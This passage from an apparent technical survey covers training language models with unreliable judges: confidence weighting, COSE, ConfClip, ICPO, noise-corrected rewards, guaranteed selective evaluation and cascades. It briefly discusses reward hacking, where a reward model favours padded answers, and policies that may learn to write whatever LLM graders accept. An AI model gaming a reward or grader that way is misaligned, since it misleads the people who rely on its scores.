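Unlike dropping the less confident verdicts, weighting also needs calibrated confidence. If a verdict has a probability $c$ of being right, the correct weight is $2c-1$, so a verdict with a confidence of 0.5 should have no influence. Using $c$ as the weight would give the first judge a signal of only 0.416. If that judge were overconfident and reported 0.99 and 0.95 instead of 0.95 and 0.65, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.90, and the signal would be 0.375, hardly better than with equal weights. Dropping the less confident half would still give 0.405.

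Some evidence suggests that weighting answers by a checker's verdicts can help even when filtering by those verdicts hurts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that treated the policy's majority answer to a question as correct and used a program that checked answers with a tool to adjust how much each vote counted. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the program accepted were correct. Using its verdicts as soft weights still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while using them to discard votes made the results worse.

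The calculation ignores that one kind of error can do more harm than the other. In code-generation experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, a gap of 0.3 led to a score of 16.0 when the checker mostly erred by rejecting correct programs and 14.6 when it mostly erred by accepting wrong ones, compared with 20.8 for a perfect checker. The calculation also ignores that the judge's errors may be correlated. If the judge tends to misjudge several answers to the same question together, extra judgements add less than the formula implies.

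Weighting also changes what the policy learns. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) points out that multiplying updates by a weight that depends on the question lowers their variance but biases the average update. For example, if a judge is less certain about hard questions, the policy will learn more from easy ones. The formula above does not account for this bias because it treats every judgement as evidence about the same thing.

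### Uncertain scores in a GRPO group

In GRPO, one unreliable score can affect every answer in its group, because it changes the group's average. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an example with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model scores a good short answer 8.0 and a padded, repetitive one 20.0. The four scores average 9.0, so after GRPO's normalization the good answer gets −0.15 and the padded one +1.66.

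Their reward model predicts a range for each score as well as the score itself. They adjust the ranges on held-out examples so that about 90% of the true scores fall inside. A wide range means that the score is unreliable, and the method converts its width into a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$. It then subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores, which leaves an estimate $\sigma_s^2$ of the real differences between answers. The weight is

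$$w_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_i^2}$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 12 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three. Then $\sigma_s^2$ is about 7.2, the padded answer has a weight of 0.05, and the others each have a weight of 0.88. The padded answer's value drops from +1.66 to about +0.19, as intended.

The good answer, however, falls from −0.15 to about −0.33, because the method still subtracts the unweighted average of 9.0, which the padded answer has inflated, and now divides by a smaller standard deviation. Computing the average with the same weights would lower it to about 5.6, well below the good answer's score.

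Pan and colleagues tested only whether the ranges identify reliable scores. On HelpSteer, a set of rated answers, the half of the scores with the narrowest ranges had a mean squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for a random half of a basic model's scores. They say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they didn't train a policy in their experiments.

### COSE: one model in four roles

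Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, did train policies with confidence weights. Their method, COSE, has a model write its own questions and grade its own answers, so errors in its judgements go straight into training. One model plays four roles, each with a different prompt:

1. The Proposer writes a question that requires several steps of reasoning.
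2. The Validator rates the question from 1 to 10. The program rejects poor questions and stores the rest.
3. The Solver answers questions drawn from this store.
4. The Judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes the Solver's reward.

The Proposer's reward is higher for well-rated questions that the Solver gets right about half the time. Training uses PPO and updates the model only on what it wrote as Proposer and Solver. The other two roles share the same parameters, so they still change during training.

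The confidence of the Validator and the Judge comes from the entropy of their token probabilities. For a token with entropy $H$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

$$c = 1 - \frac{H}{\log V}$$

This is the formula for output consistency applied to the next token, so it is 1 if the model is certain. COSE averages the value over the whole response, including the written reasoning. With $v$ as the Validator's rating of the question on a scale from 0 to 1, $c_V$ as the Validator's confidence and $c_J$ as the Judge's, the weight of a Solver update is

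$$w = \text{clip}(v\, c_V\, c_J,\; 0.1,\; 1)$$

The clip raises any value below 0.1 to 0.1, so the model still learns a little from its most doubtful judgements. Proposer updates use the same formula without $c_J$.

In one of the paper's examples, the Solver correctly works out the speed of a train that covers 60 km in 45 minutes. The weight is 0.78 × 0.91 × 0.94, or about 0.67. In the other, a 240-litre tank fills at 12 litres a minute while leaking 4. The Solver answers that the tank will be full after 20 minutes, but the correct time is 30. The Judge scores this answer 0.55, with a confidence of only 0.31. The product is 0.51 × 0.62 × 0.31, or 0.098, which the clip raises to 0.10. The wrong answer therefore has about a seventh as much influence as the correct one.

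Real confidences are unlikely to vary this much. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, $\log V$ is about 11.9, so a model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has a confidence of 0.94. An average of 0.31 would mean that the model was typically as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 3,700 tokens, and its output would be incoherent. Both confidences probably stay close to 1, and most of the variation in the weights comes from the Validator's rating. Measuring entropy only at the token that states the rating, relative to the ten possible ratings, would give a more sensitive signal.

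COSE also uses confidence to choose which questions the Solver practices on. If $p$ is the average rating of the Solver's answers to a question, the chance of drawing that question is proportional to

$$v\, c_V \max\big(4p(1-p),\; 0.1\big)$$

The last factor is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.36 when $p$ is 0.9, so practice concentrates on questions of medium difficulty. The Judge's confidence does not appear here, which is a weakness. If the Judge can't assess the answers to a question and gives them all middling ratings, $p$ will also be near 0.5, and the Solver will practice often on that question.

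### What the COSE results support

Wei and colleagues compared COSE with three other methods in which models learn from questions they wrote themselves. Of the three, MAE did best on general reasoning. Like COSE, it relies on a language model's judgements, but it gives them all the same weight. The table shows average scores on ten general reasoning benchmarks and four programming benchmarks.

| Model | Reasoning, untrained | Reasoning, MAE | Reasoning, COSE | Code, untrained | Code, COSE |
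|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46.60 | 52.43 | 86.50 | 44.12 | 48.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.55 | 60.33 | 62.45 | 69.47 | 70.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.30 | 83.50 | 86.31 | 54.02 | 54.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.10 | 83.66 | 86.82 | 74.80 | 75.13 |

The result for Qwen2.5-3B is the most believable of the large gains. COSE raised the model's reasoning average by 7.9 points and beat MAE by 2.1 points, though not on every benchmark. COSE scored 95.0% on SQuAD, a reading test, compared with MAE's 92.3%, but only 53.0% on TriviaQA, compared with 60.1%.

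The 0.6-billion-parameter model's jump from 46.6 to 86.5 is too large to support a conclusion without an explanation. Its MMLU score rose from 44% to 95%, above the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's 93%. It seems unlikely that a small model could acquire that much academic knowledge by answering its own reasoning questions for 260 training steps.

The scoring method may partly explain the results. GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial model, graded the reasoning and math answers, including those to multiple-choice questions. A policy trained to satisfy a language-model judge may learn to write in a way that other language models also tend to accept. On the programming benchmarks, where automated tests scored the code, the small model gained only 4.2 points and Llama gained 0.5.

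Some scores are also surprisingly high before training. Wei and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B scored 85% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, before they trained it. *ICPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 36.8% for the base version of that model. The two teams may have used different versions and prompts, but that is unlikely to explain a 48-point difference.

Wei and colleagues tested the contribution of weighting only on the two models with the largest jumps:

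| | Qwen3-0.6B: reasoning, math, code | Llama 3.2 3B: reasoning, math, code |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.36, 79.64, 48.33 | 86.31, 81.41, 54.47 |
| Without weights on the updates | 80.74, 69.28, 45.12 | 81.03, 68.92, 50.36 |

Without the weights, the small model still reached 80.7 on reasoning, compared with 85.36 for the full method, so weighting accounts for only a small part of its improvement. (The main results list the full method at 86.50.) Changing how practice questions were chosen had less effect, lowering Llama's reasoning average to about 84.

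The programming scores are the best evidence for weighting, because they don't depend on a language model's grading. Llama's score fell from 54.0 to 50.4 after training without weights but was about 54.5 after training with them. Weighting may therefore have prevented some harm from bad judgements. It may also have helped by making the updates smaller, since every weight is at most 1. Training with every weight set to the full method's average would separate these explanations.

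The role of confidence itself remains unclear. Replacing entropy with each of four other measures, such as the gap between the two most probable tokens, left the small model's reasoning average between 84.8 and 85.4. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but the scores would also be this close if the Validator's rating accounted for most of the weighting's effect. A test with weights based on that rating alone would show what confidence adds.

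### Weights from the policy's own confidence

COSE's weights reflect uncertainty about a judgement, while other methods adjust the reward using the policy's confidence in its answer. Both examples below keep the right-or-wrong verdict in the reward, unlike methods that reward confidence alone.

ConfClip, from Zhang and colleagues, measures confidence as the length-normalized probability $s$ of the whole response. A correct answer earns a reward of $s$ and an incorrect one earns $-s$. The idea is that a correct answer given with low confidence may be a lucky guess and deserves less reward, while a confident mistake is a sign of serious misunderstanding and deserves a larger penalty.

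This reward can make training collapse when used on its own. For example, a group might have one correct answer with probability 0.4 and three wrong ones with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The rewards are then 0.4, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.1, with an average of −0.375. The wrong answer with probability 0.1 scores above this average, so GRPO makes it more probable. In one experiment, the policy soon produced only wrong answers with extremely low confidence.

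To prevent this, ConfClip limits rewards for correct answers to between 0.8 and 1, and those for wrong answers to between −1 and −0.8. The rewards in the example become 0.8, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.8, with an average of −0.45, so all three wrong answers are now below average. Confidence has much less influence, because it can now change a reward by at most 0.2.

When every answer is wrong, clipping doesn't remove the incentive to lower confidence. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the clipped rewards are −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.8. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the least confident answer gets +1.73, exactly as it would without clipping. The incentive disappears only once all the probabilities are below 0.8, because the rewards are then equal, so clipping does limit how far confidence can fall.

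ICPO adjusts rewards in the opposite direction, with a bonus for answers the policy considers less likely. Wang and colleagues argue that a correct but improbable answer has more to teach the policy, and that rewarding familiar answers discourages exploration. If $\pi_k$ is the average token probability of answer $k$, the bonus depends on

$$S_k = \delta\left(\sum_{j:\,\pi_j > \pi_k} \frac{\log \pi_j}{\log \pi_k} \;-\; \log \pi_{\max}\right)$$

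where $\delta$ is a constant and $\pi_{\max}$ is the highest probability in the group. For three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the scores are 0.58δ, 0.58δ and 0.11δ. The division by $\log \pi_k$ stops the bonus from growing without limit for very unlikely answers.

The final reward is $R + \omega \min(S_k, |R|/\tau)$. Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, 90% for correctness and 10% for format, and $\tau$ is another constant. In the right format, a correct answer has $R = 1$ and a wrong one has $R = 0.1$, so the limit on the bonus is ten times higher for the correct answer. The weight $\omega$ rises during the first 40% of training and then declines.

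This limit depends on the judge being right. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, that answer also qualifies for the larger bonus. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when rewards are completely wrong, because it then promotes the answers it should suppress.

Both methods report modest improvements over GRPO. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method and model | Benchmark | GRPO | With confidence |
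|---|---|---|---|
| ConfClip, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| ConfClip, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 71.5 | 72.4 |
| ConfClip, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 82.3 | 85.2 |
| ICPO, Qwen2.5-7B | Average of four general benchmarks | 54.7 | 57.2 |
| ICPO, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 76.5 | 76.2 |
| ICPO, Llama 3.1 8B | Average of four general benchmarks | 44.4 | 47.1 |

Oddly, rewarding confident correct answers and rewarding unlikely correct ones both help. One possible reason is that each method gives different rewards to answers that would otherwise earn the same reward and so provide no training signal.

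An experiment with ICPO fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on questions whose sampled answers had been all correct or all wrong. GRPO raised the model's MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 56.2%, and ICPO raised it to 68.5%. Adding small random differences to the rewards would be a useful comparison, because it would break the ties without using confidence.

That comparison matters especially for Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the result shows that a gain on this benchmark is weak evidence that a reward contains useful information.

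ICPO's test with noisy rewards is closer to the problem of an unreliable judge, although random noise is milder than systematic error. The researchers added random noise to the rewards for 40% of the training data in each round. GRPO's performance deteriorated severely, while ICPO kept improving. But this much noise does not always cause such a collapse. In another study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise.

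The policy's confidence can't show which of the judge's verdicts are wrong. If a judge accepts a common misconception, ConfClip's reward for it will increase with the policy's confidence. ICPO would give that misconception a smaller bonus, but would give a larger one to an unusual mistake that the judge accepts.

### Correcting for known error rates

When a judge's overall error rates are known, a pipeline can correct the rewards without a confidence for each verdict. If the judge gives a reward $\tilde r$ of 0 or 1, accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the corrected reward is

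$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

The corrected reward averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated that the AceMath reward model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The denominator is therefore 0.588, and the corrected reward is 1.67 for an accepted answer and −0.03 for a rejected one. A correct answer is accepted 60.8% of the time and rejected 39.2% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 1.

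To measure the error rates, the researchers set aside 20% of GSM8K's training problems, or about 1,494, and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. This takes little effort, but a reward model may catch an altered number more easily than a mistake the policy would make. The true rate of accepted errors during training could therefore be higher than 2.0%.

For Llama 3.2 1B, the correction raised accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2% with AceMath and from 64.0% to 68.5% with another reward model. Qwen3-0.6B gained about 2.3 points with each. These experiments used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

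However, the correction only rescales the update, because subtracting the group's average removes the constant $\rho^+$ and the same denominator applies to every answer. For AceMath, it multiplies the uncorrected update by 1/0.588, or 1.70. The corrected update favors the same answers, but more strongly relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model. A larger learning rate and a weaker penalty could have a similar effect.

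One result supports this interpretation. In a test with artificial noise, Llama reached 71.0% with corrected rewards, compared with 65.7% with perfect ones. Corrected noisy rewards can't contain more information than perfect rewards, so larger updates are at least as plausible an explanation as the regularization effect that El Mansouri and colleagues suggest. Training with uncorrected rewards and larger steps would test whether update size explains the gain.

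Theory does predict a benefit from stronger updates in some cases. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers the final accuracy when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a question the model initially gets right half the time, a judge that flips 20% of rewards, and a penalty weight of 1, their formula gives GRPO a final accuracy of about 78%, compared with nearly 100% for perfect rewards. With a penalty weight of 0.1, both end near 100%, and the noise only slows learning.

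El Mansouri and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation in standard GRPO cancels the correction completely, so they also estimate what the standard deviation would be without noise. For Qwen3-0.6B, the full correction raised accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with AceMath.

They also tried correcting the rewards but keeping the ordinary division, which they prove is equivalent to making no correction. Accuracy was 72.8% with the first reward model and 73.1% with AceMath, compared with 76.5% and 72.4% without correction. They take the drop with the first model as confirmation that both parts of the correction are necessary. But equivalent algorithms should differ only by chance, so results can vary by 3.7 points between runs, and gains of two or three points from single runs are weak evidence.

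If the error rates differ between types of question, the correction shifts the balance between them in the opposite direction to confidence weighting. It divides by the gap, so it gives the most weight to questions on which the judge is least reliable. For the judge with error rates of 5% and 35%, the two halves would have weights of 1.11 and 3.33. The useful signal would fall to 0.16, compared with 0.36 for equal weights and 0.45 for weighting by the gap. However, the average update is the same as with perfect rewards, so training doesn't shift towards questions that are easy to judge. Correction therefore makes more sense when judgements are plentiful and every type of question has to count equally.

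*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) applied the same formula to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers measured this judge's errors separately for macOS, Windows and Linux, then trained agents with PPO.

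| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw rewards | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One agent per system, raw rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One agent per system, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Corrected rewards were better in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 8.5 points. Surprisingly, the average gain was larger with one agent per system (5.1 points), where the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, than with one agent for all three systems (1.6 points), where it also changes how much each system counts. The scale of the rewards may therefore matter more here than the removal of bias.

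The judge was weakest on Linux, where its reported results imply that it rejected 52% of completed tasks and accepted 25% of failures. The denominator is 0.23, so the correction multiplies differences in reward, and any noise, by more than four. Small errors in the measured rates also have a large effect. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest limiting the corrected rewards in such cases, or having the judge abstain when its confidence is low. They also warn that the error rates may change as the agent improves.

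A pipeline can update these estimates during training. In Gupta and Joshi's method, a small model rechecks about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects, to keep a running estimate of how many correct answers the checker misses. When the checker wrongly rejected answers because of their format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the natural errors of real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. An overall error rate doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong, so it can't correct errors that favor particular wrong answers.

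## Dropping doubtful judgements or sending them to a stronger judge

Weighting gives every judgement some influence. A stricter approach is to set a confidence cut-off, train only on the judgements above it, and drop the rest or pass them to a better judge. With enough labelled examples, a developer can choose the cut-off so that no more than a given share of the judgements kept will be wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to do this for judges that compare two answers and called it selective evaluation.

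### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The developer first chooses a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the share of kept judgements that may disagree with people. The developer also chooses $\delta$, the tolerated chance that the guarantee is false because the labelled examples happened to be unusually easy. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500 labelled comparisons and $\delta = 0.1$.

For a given cut-off, let $n$ be the number of labelled comparisons that pass it and $k$ the number of those on which the judge disagrees with people. The observed error rate $k/n$ may be too low by luck, so the method uses the highest true rate at which so few errors would still be reasonably likely:

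$$R^+ = \max\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ judgements that are each wrong with probability $R$. Statisticians have used this limit, the Clopper–Pearson bound, since 1934.

In the simplest case, $k = 0$, the probability of seeing no errors is $(1-R)^n$, so certifying 90% agreement requires $0.9^n$ to be at most 0.1. Since $0.9^{21}$ is 0.109 and $0.9^{22}$ is 0.098, the developer needs 22 kept judgements with no errors.

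Trying many cut-offs and picking the most generous one that passes would raise the risk of choosing a bad cut-off that passed by luck. Jung and colleagues avoid this by starting at the strictest cut-off, lowering it step by step, and stopping when the bound first exceeds $\alpha$. The search can end at a bad cut-off only if the first bad one it reaches passes, which happens with a probability of at most $\delta$. In practice, the search has to start below the strictest cut-offs, because a cut-off that keeps fewer than 22 examples can't pass even if the judge makes no errors.

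A weaker guarantee needs fewer labels. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) limits the error rate on average over all the sets of labelled examples a developer might have drawn. For a 10% limit, its rule adds 0.9 for each wrong judgement it keeps, subtracts 0.1 for each correct one, and requires a total of −1 or less. If $k$ of the kept judgements are wrong, the rule therefore requires at least $10(k+1)$ kept judgements in total.

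| Errors among the kept examples | Kept examples needed, *Trust or Escalate* | Kept examples needed, *SCOPE* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 10 |
| 1 | 38 | 20 |
| 2 | 52 | 30 |
| 5 | 91 | 60 |

In tests with four open judges, *SCOPE* had average error rates of 9.7% to 9.9%. It kept 25–54% of comparisons on MT-Bench, 43–58% on Chatbot Arena (people's votes between two chatbots' answers) and 59–98% on RewardBench. Because the average error rates are so close to the limit, many individual runs must have exceeded it. Someone who calibrates a filter once and then trains on its output may prefer the stricter rule.

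Both guarantees limit the number of errors but not their direction, so the 10% of kept judgements that are wrong may all share one bias, such as a preference for flattery.

### Judges overestimate their agreement with people

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score leaves few judgements above the cut-off. Jung and colleagues found that the usual scores were poor. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with human preferences between answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people in 72% of comparisons. The ECE was 0.217 for its token probabilities and 0.215 for its stated confidence.

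Their alternative, simulated annotators, shows the judge a few past choices by one person and then reads the judge's probabilities for the new comparison. It repeats this for several people, usually five, and averages the results. If the simulated people disagree, the average moves towards 0.5. The method reduced GPT-4-turbo's ECE to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. The ECE of the much weaker Mistral-7B fell even more, from 0.374 to 0.075.

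Simulating real people accounts for only a small part of this improvement in calibration. When the researchers replaced the people's choices with random ones, GPT-4-turbo still had an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.71. About 85% of the improvement therefore came from showing the judge varied examples and averaging, regardless of the examples' labels.

*SCOPE* gets a better ranking with less computation. It asks the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averages the probabilities, much as Lee and colleagues did to make soft labels. On MT-Bench, this gave Qwen2.5-14B an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.60 for simulated annotators. Stated confidence was no better than chance for any of the four judges, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.50.

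*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared ways to choose which prompts to send to a better source of labels, using 500 prompts and a budget for sending a quarter of them. Choosing by the gap between the judge's scores, which treats 8 and 3 as a surer judgement than 6 and 5, achieved 5% of the best possible gain. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score and choosing the prompts with the widest intervals achieved 26%, and running the judge several times worked about as well.

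### Cascades of judges

In a cascade, a more expensive judge handles the cases that a cheap judge drops. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. They set the first judge's cut-off, calibrated the second judge on the labelled examples that the first had dropped, and calibrated the third on those that the second had dropped. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays within the limit if each judge's rate does.

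However, the chances of a false guarantee add up across judges, so each judge gets only a third of $\delta$. Certifying 90% agreement then takes at least 33 error-free examples per judge instead of 22, and these must come from cases that were hard for the earlier judges.

The table shows results for TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement. The researchers repeated each test 1,000 times with different random splits of the data.

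| Method | Comparisons kept | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no filter | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, observed error rate below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with guarantee | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The second row is the naive threshold, which assumes the judge's confidence is calibrated. The method in the third row uses labelled examples but leaves no margin for chance variation in them. It keeps about as many comparisons as the cascade but misses the target more than half the time, so the margin is worth including.

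Dropping so much helps training less than the higher agreement suggests. By the measure of useful signal used for weighting, the kept 55.7%, at 90% agreement, are worth about 0.36, compared with 0.33 for using every GPT-4-turbo verdict at 79% agreement.

The savings also depend on how the pipeline computes confidence. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, a cascade with one simulated annotator per judge kept 60.9% of comparisons and cost 66% as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every comparison. With five simulated annotators per judge, it kept 63.2% but cost 2.8 times as much as the single GPT-4-turbo calls.

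A stronger judge can't settle every comparison that a weaker one drops, because some are matters of taste. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each of 600 comparisons. On average, 90% of people sided with the majority on the comparisons that the cascade judged, and 82% on those it dropped.

### Newer tests of the guarantee

All three models in that cascade are now outdated. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, which are newer but still much weaker than the best models of 2026. With $\delta = 0.1$, at least 90% of runs should reach the target of 85% agreement.

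| Dataset | Kept, simulated annotators | Runs that met the target | Kept, learned confidence | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The guarantee failed on TL;DR and failed badly on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Jin and colleagues blame confidence scores that don't rise steadily with agreement. To fix this, they train a small neural network to rank the judge's correct verdicts above its wrong ones. This helped on every dataset, but the guarantee still failed on TL;DR and HH-RLHF. The network also needs about 3,000 training examples per dataset. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities given every subset of each simulated annotator's examples, so five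 annotators with five examples each require 155 runs of the judge per comparison.

A badly ordered score is probably not the full explanation for the failed runs. It should only reduce the number of judgements kept, because the guarantee holds for any order of cut-offs fixed in advance, as long as the search stops at the first one that fails. The problem may start at the top of the scale, where too few examples remain for any cut-off to pass. A program that skips the failed cut-offs there and accepts any lower one that passes would lose the guarantee. Test noise may also contribute, since a run counts as a failure even if agreement on a finite test set is only just below 85%.

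A judge's confidence is less reliable when it chooses among many answers. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues measured how often a stricter confidence cut-off gave lower agreement with humans than a looser one. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, this happened in 14% of pairs of cut-offs with five candidate answers and 34% with twenty, where 50% would mean no relation between cut-off and agreement. They suggest first making a shortlist that contains the human favorite with a set probability, then picking one answer from it or abstaining. Within such shortlists, it happened in at most 2% of pairs for the same judge. Because the success rates of the two stages multiply, allowing 10% error at each guarantees only 81% agreement, and a 90% target requires about 5% at each.

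An uncertain judge can also get help from a search engine. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad had judges check factual answers from memory first. If a judge was too uncertain, a program gave it web search results, and the judge abstained only if it was still too uncertain. With a tolerated error rate of 20%, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of TriviaQA cases from memory and needed search for the rest. Search can supply knowledge the judge lacks, which a second judge with the same gaps could not.

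The method picks the pair of cut-offs that keeps the most verdicts, but the bound strictly holds only for a pair chosen in advance. A conservative version divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs tried. With 1,000 candidates for each cut-off, there are a million pairs, and certifying 90% agreement would then require 153 error-free examples instead of 22.

### Routing comparisons during reinforcement learning

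The methods so far judge a fixed set of answers. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, routed comparisons between two judges while training a policy. A fast reward model judged most comparisons, and DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judged the ones the reward model was uncertain about.

Xu and colleagues use a reward model that reads a question with two answers and outputs an estimate $g$ of how much better the first one is. They chose to score pairs because uncertainty about separate scores is poorly defined. One reward model could score every answer to a question five points higher than another model does and still agree with it on every comparison, so a difference between their scores may not reflect any disagreement about how the answers compare.

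The uncertainty comes from the distance between the new pair and the training data:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + 10\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers computed from the model's activations for this pair. The matrix $\Sigma$ comes from an extra pass over the training data, and its effect is small in directions that the data covered well. The value of $u$ is close to 1 for a familiar pair and higher for an unfamiliar one. The estimated difference is $g/u$, so unfamiliarity also shrinks it.

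Routing depends only on $u$, not on how close $g$ is to zero, because a stronger judge can fill gaps in the reward model's knowledge but adds little when two answers are equally good. When $u$ exceeds the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the program records a difference of 2 or −2 for a preference and 0 for a tie.

For a group of $K$ answers to one prompt, the value that multiplies answer $i$'s update is its average lead over the others:

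$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} d_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the estimated difference between answers $i$ and $j$, from either source. Suppose one of four answers leads two of the others by 1.0 and 0.4 and trails the third by 2.0. Its value is −0.2, so training would make it slightly less probable. If the last comparison goes to DeepSeek-R1, which reverses it, the value becomes 3.4/3, or about 1.13. The third answer's value falls by 1.33, and the other two values stay the same. An unreliable comparison therefore affects only two answers, while an unreliable score in GRPO affects the whole group.

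On benchmarks, sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge clearly beat sending the same number chosen at random. RM-Bench contains pairs in which style can mislead a reward model.

| Comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RM-Bench, by uncertainty | RM-Bench, at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

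Uncertainty routing obtained 69% of the possible improvement with 44% of the calls. Routing can even beat both models, because they make their mistakes on different questions. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the reward model scored 95.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.5%, but sending the most uncertain 42.5% of all RewardBench comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised the chat score to 98.3%.

Comparing the methods by number of calls somewhat overstates the advantage of selecting by uncertainty, because DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, sending it 24.1% of comparisons, chosen by uncertainty, took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy. Sending it 42.5%, chosen at random, took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. The advantage was therefore 1.5 points for equal time, compared with 2.4 or 2.5 for equal numbers of calls.

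The benefit to the trained policy is much less certain. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 19,456 prompts and tested it on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. They used three thresholds.

| Comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Win rate, by uncertainty | Win rate, at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
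| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Uncertainty routing was ahead by 1.2 to 2.4 points, but each win rate has a margin of error of about two points. Random routing at 6.5% also did worse than no routing, although there is no obvious reason why a few thousand verdicts from a better judge should do harm. Differences of a point or two may therefore be noise. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected lead over random routing was 0.5 to 1.2 points. The researchers didn't train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging everything, so we don't know how much there was to gain.

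A threshold chosen on a benchmark can also send a very different share of comparisons to the stronger judge in training. One threshold sent about a quarter of benchmark comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, but only 6.6% of those in training. This difference matters when planning a budget or staying within a provider's rate limit.

### Lowering uncertain rewards

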